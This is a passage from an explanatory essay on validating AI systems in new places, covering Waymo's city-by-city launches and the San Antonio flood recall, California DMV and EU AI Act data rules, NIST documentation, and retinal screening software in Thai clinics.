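In American cities, the next stages have been driverless operation without public riders, rides for invited members of the public, and finally a service open to everyone. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company compares its software's driving in each new city with a "proven baseline" and looks for local peculiarities. It then adjusts the software where necessary and tests it on the road and in simulation. This is much like a test in a held-out region followed by local training. Waymo reports that it finds fewer peculiarities with each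 new city. The announcement does not give the baseline or specify how close to it the software's driving in a new city must come.

Waymo's safety record is good evidence that the approach has worked overall. Over more than 400 million driverless kilometres, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have in the cities where it operates. Because the figure combines all those cities, a new city with a few dozen cars hardly affects it.

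The dates for San Diego show how the company's stages and the state's approvals fit together:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | The DMV approves driverless deployment |
| 28 January 2026 | Waymo asks the Public Utilities Commission to approve its updated passenger safety plan |
| July 2026 | Waymo moves to driverless operation |
| 14 August 2026 | The commission approves the plan |
| Around 1 September 2026 | Waymo invites its first public riders |
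| 14 October 2026 | Waymo opens the service to everyone |

The approvals come from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The other dates come from Quartz (2026), CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) and Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

The DMV thus gave its permission about eight months before Waymo took the drivers out of its cars. It approved Sacramento on the same day as San Diego, but Waymo began its "initial phase" of manual driving in Sacramento only in February 2026, as CleanTechnica's *Waymo Entering Boston & Sacramento* (2026) reports. Waymo may have collected some data in the city earlier, but the approval cannot have depended on a local test that had not yet started. The main safeguard for Sacramento at that point was Waymo's own procedure. In its application, the company promises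 thorough validation before it operates without drivers in any new area.

A company can do some of its preparation for a new city elsewhere. Before entering Denver, Waymo practised for winter in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York regions, according to Quartz. That exposes the software to snow, but not to Denver's streets under snow.

### The San Antonio flood

Waymo opened its San Antonio service in late February 2026. On 20 April, an empty car slowed down but still drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). The water swept the car away, and the company suspended service in the city, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

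The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, published Waymo's description of the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). According to the report, a Waymo car on a faster road may slow but not stop after it detects a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. The software could evidently detect floodwater at least some of the time, so the case is not a clear example of a transfer gap in perception. But perception may have been part of the problem, because Waymo later also improved its flood detection.

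The recall covered 3,791 cars nationwide, so the fault was not unique to San Antonio. Cities differ in how often a car meets the conditions that expose it. CultureMap San Antonio reports that service resumed first in less flood-prone places such as Phoenix and Los Angeles. If a car in a wet city meets a flooded high-speed road once in 200,000 miles, a local test of 25,000 miles has a 12% chance of including one. In the dry season, that chance might be close to zero.

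Waymo's first response was to restrict its cars' operating domain. NHTSA (2026) lists tighter weather limits and updated maps as the interim remedy, which the whole fleet had received by 20 April. Transport Topics (2026) adds that the company limited access to faster roads where flash floods might occur. Despite these limits, another car became stranded in Atlanta in May after heavy rain. Service for riders in San Antonio resumed in September, after the company had also changed its weather alerts.

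### What California checks and what it leaves to the company

The DMV adopted stricter rules on 28 April 2026, after it had approved San Diego and Sacramento. A company new to the state must now drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy ordinary-sized cars, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company that already has a deployment permit faces a shorter list when it wants to add an area:

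| Matter | What the DMV requires | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | An approved amendment before deployment | When to open the service, and on which of the approved streets |
| Test driving | 25,000 miles on public roads throughout the intended domain | How many of those miles to drive in the new area |
| Safety case, a structured argument that the cars are safe | An updated version with data from road tests or simulation | Which tests to run and how to measure the results |
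| Readiness | Certification that the company is satisfied the cars are safe | What standard would satisfy it |
| Local authorities | Written notice of the roads, dates and hours | How to respond to local concerns |

Twenty cars each driving 150 miles a day would finish 25,000 miles in just over eight days. If they had no serious failures and the miles were independent, the test would show with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less often than about once every 8,300 miles. It could easily expose a common problem such as misread traffic lights, but not a rare, fatal one. Driving in other cities can supply some of the missing evidence, to the extent that the assessors have reason to think the new city is no more dangerous.

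The safety case could therefore matter more than the mileage. It must cover the safety of the AI, among other things, and the DMV may ask outside experts to help review it. The rules set no minimum score for perception in the new area. The DMV must be satisfied that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk". The rules do not define that term, as the law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). This discretion lets the DMV demand more evidence for a difficult city, but it also means that residents cannot tell from an approval how well the perception system performed there.

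The Public Utilities Commission does not fill that gap, because it leaves road safety to the DMV. It reviews how a company protects its passengers, such as how they identify the right car and call for help. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion partly because stalled cars might block buses or trolley tracks, which it said had happened during a power outage in San Francisco. Commission staff ruled the objection out of scope. They also rejected the agency's request for local control because they considered it a matter for general rulemaking. The commission had earlier declined to give cities a veto, and Waymo argued that vetoes would create a patchwork of local rules. But a regulator can ask a transit agency about trolley crossings and test the cars there without giving the agency a veto.

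After deployment, the DMV can reduce a company's domain by area, type of road or weather. *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026), from the local outlet Focal News, reports one such restriction, which barred Waymo from California freeways on 17 November after several safety incidents. Later that month the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo's written domain mentions neither closed lanes nor hand signals. These faults affected the whole fleet, but hand signals could also become a geographic problem if police in another country use different gestures.

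### Local data under the EU AI Act

Article 10(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems, where "validation" has its machine learning sense. To the extent that the intended purpose requires, the data must take into account features particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use. Under Article 42(1), authorities presume that a system complies with this requirement if its developers trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting.

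Does the presumption show that the system works? Suppose two companies offer Finland software that watches road cameras and closes a tunnel lane when a vehicle stops in it. Software that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic can count as high-risk. The results of a Finnish test are:

| System | Trained on Finnish data | Tested on Finnish data | Stopped vehicles found | Presumed to meet Article 10(4) |
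|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | 60% | Yes |
| Second | No | Yes | 95% | No |

The first system gets the presumption even though it misses four in ten stopped vehicles, because the presumption depends on where the data came from, not on the test result. The second system could still comply with Article 10(4), but its developer would have to show this without the presumption. The presumption is therefore evidence only about a company's choice of data. Even that evidence is imprecise, because the Act does not define how many places, seasons or images are needed to "reflect" a setting.

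Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use, and Article 9 requires tests against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. However, the Act sets no minimum accuracy and does not require a separate score for each country. A provider could report that its system finds 90% of stopped vehicles across Europe even if it finds only 60% in Finland. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment, so no outside body checks the data before the system is sold.

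These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, and moving a system from Spain to Finland does not in itself change its design. Existing systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

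Article 10 also does not apply directly to cars, which fall under the EU's vehicle approval laws. However, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI in vehicles. The Act does not cover military systems at all.

### Recording where the evidence ends

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends that developers show a system is valid and reliable before deployment and document the limits on how well it generalizes beyond the conditions in which they developed it.

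For the building detector, the mapping agency might usefully record that it tested only in country A, on 50-centimetre dry-season images, and that few of the houses had thatched roofs. The relief organisation would then know to start its own test with thatched villages and wet-season images. Recording only that "performance may vary in other regions" would meet the framework's wording but would not help anyone plan a test.

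The framework has no approval step, so a developer can document that a system is untested in country B and sell it there anyway. The record still helps a careful buyer, who can require a local test in the contract. The seller would also find it harder to claim later that nobody knew of the limit.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A medical example shows the risk of relying on local data alone. Google developed software to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program*, Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested it on about 25,000 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The software found more of the cases that needed referral than the human graders did, but the test included only images clear enough to grade.

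Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then studied the software's use in 11 Thai clinics in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Many of the clinics could not darken the room properly, which made some photographs too poor for the software to grade. The software rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first months. Some patients with rejected images had to travel to a specialist elsewhere, even if a nurse saw nothing wrong.

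Suppose the software finds 90% of the disease in images it accepts, and disease is equally common in those it rejects. If each image represents one patient, the software finds 0.79 × 90%, or about 71%, of all cases on its own. The rest depends on whether people make the journey. No test restricted to clear images could have revealed this, even though the images came from the right country, because the difference that mattered was between one room and another.

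In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose that each hospital or clinic test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test at intervals, because patients, equipment and working habits change. In the Thai clinics, such a test would have exposed the lighting problem if it had included every photograph the nurses took.

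A small clinic may be unable to do its own validation. It may lack a specialist to provide the correct diagnoses, a statistician to analyse them, or enough patients. A clinic that screens 800 people a year, of whom 5% need referral, sees 40 such cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 100 to 200 cases. The clinic would need two and a half years to reach 100, and by then the software or the camera may have changed.

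Clinics could share the work by pooling their results, and the software's seller or a health ministry could pay for the diagnoses. Pooling makes it easier to estimate average accuracy but can hide poor results from one badly lit room. Each clinic can check its own lighting by counting rejected photographs, which is much less expensive because it requires no specialist. If the software rejects 21 of the first 100, the true rejection rate is probably between 13% and 29%, high enough to justify fixing the lighting before anyone pays for diagnoses. The clinics still need the shared test to measure how often the software misreads the photographs it accepts.
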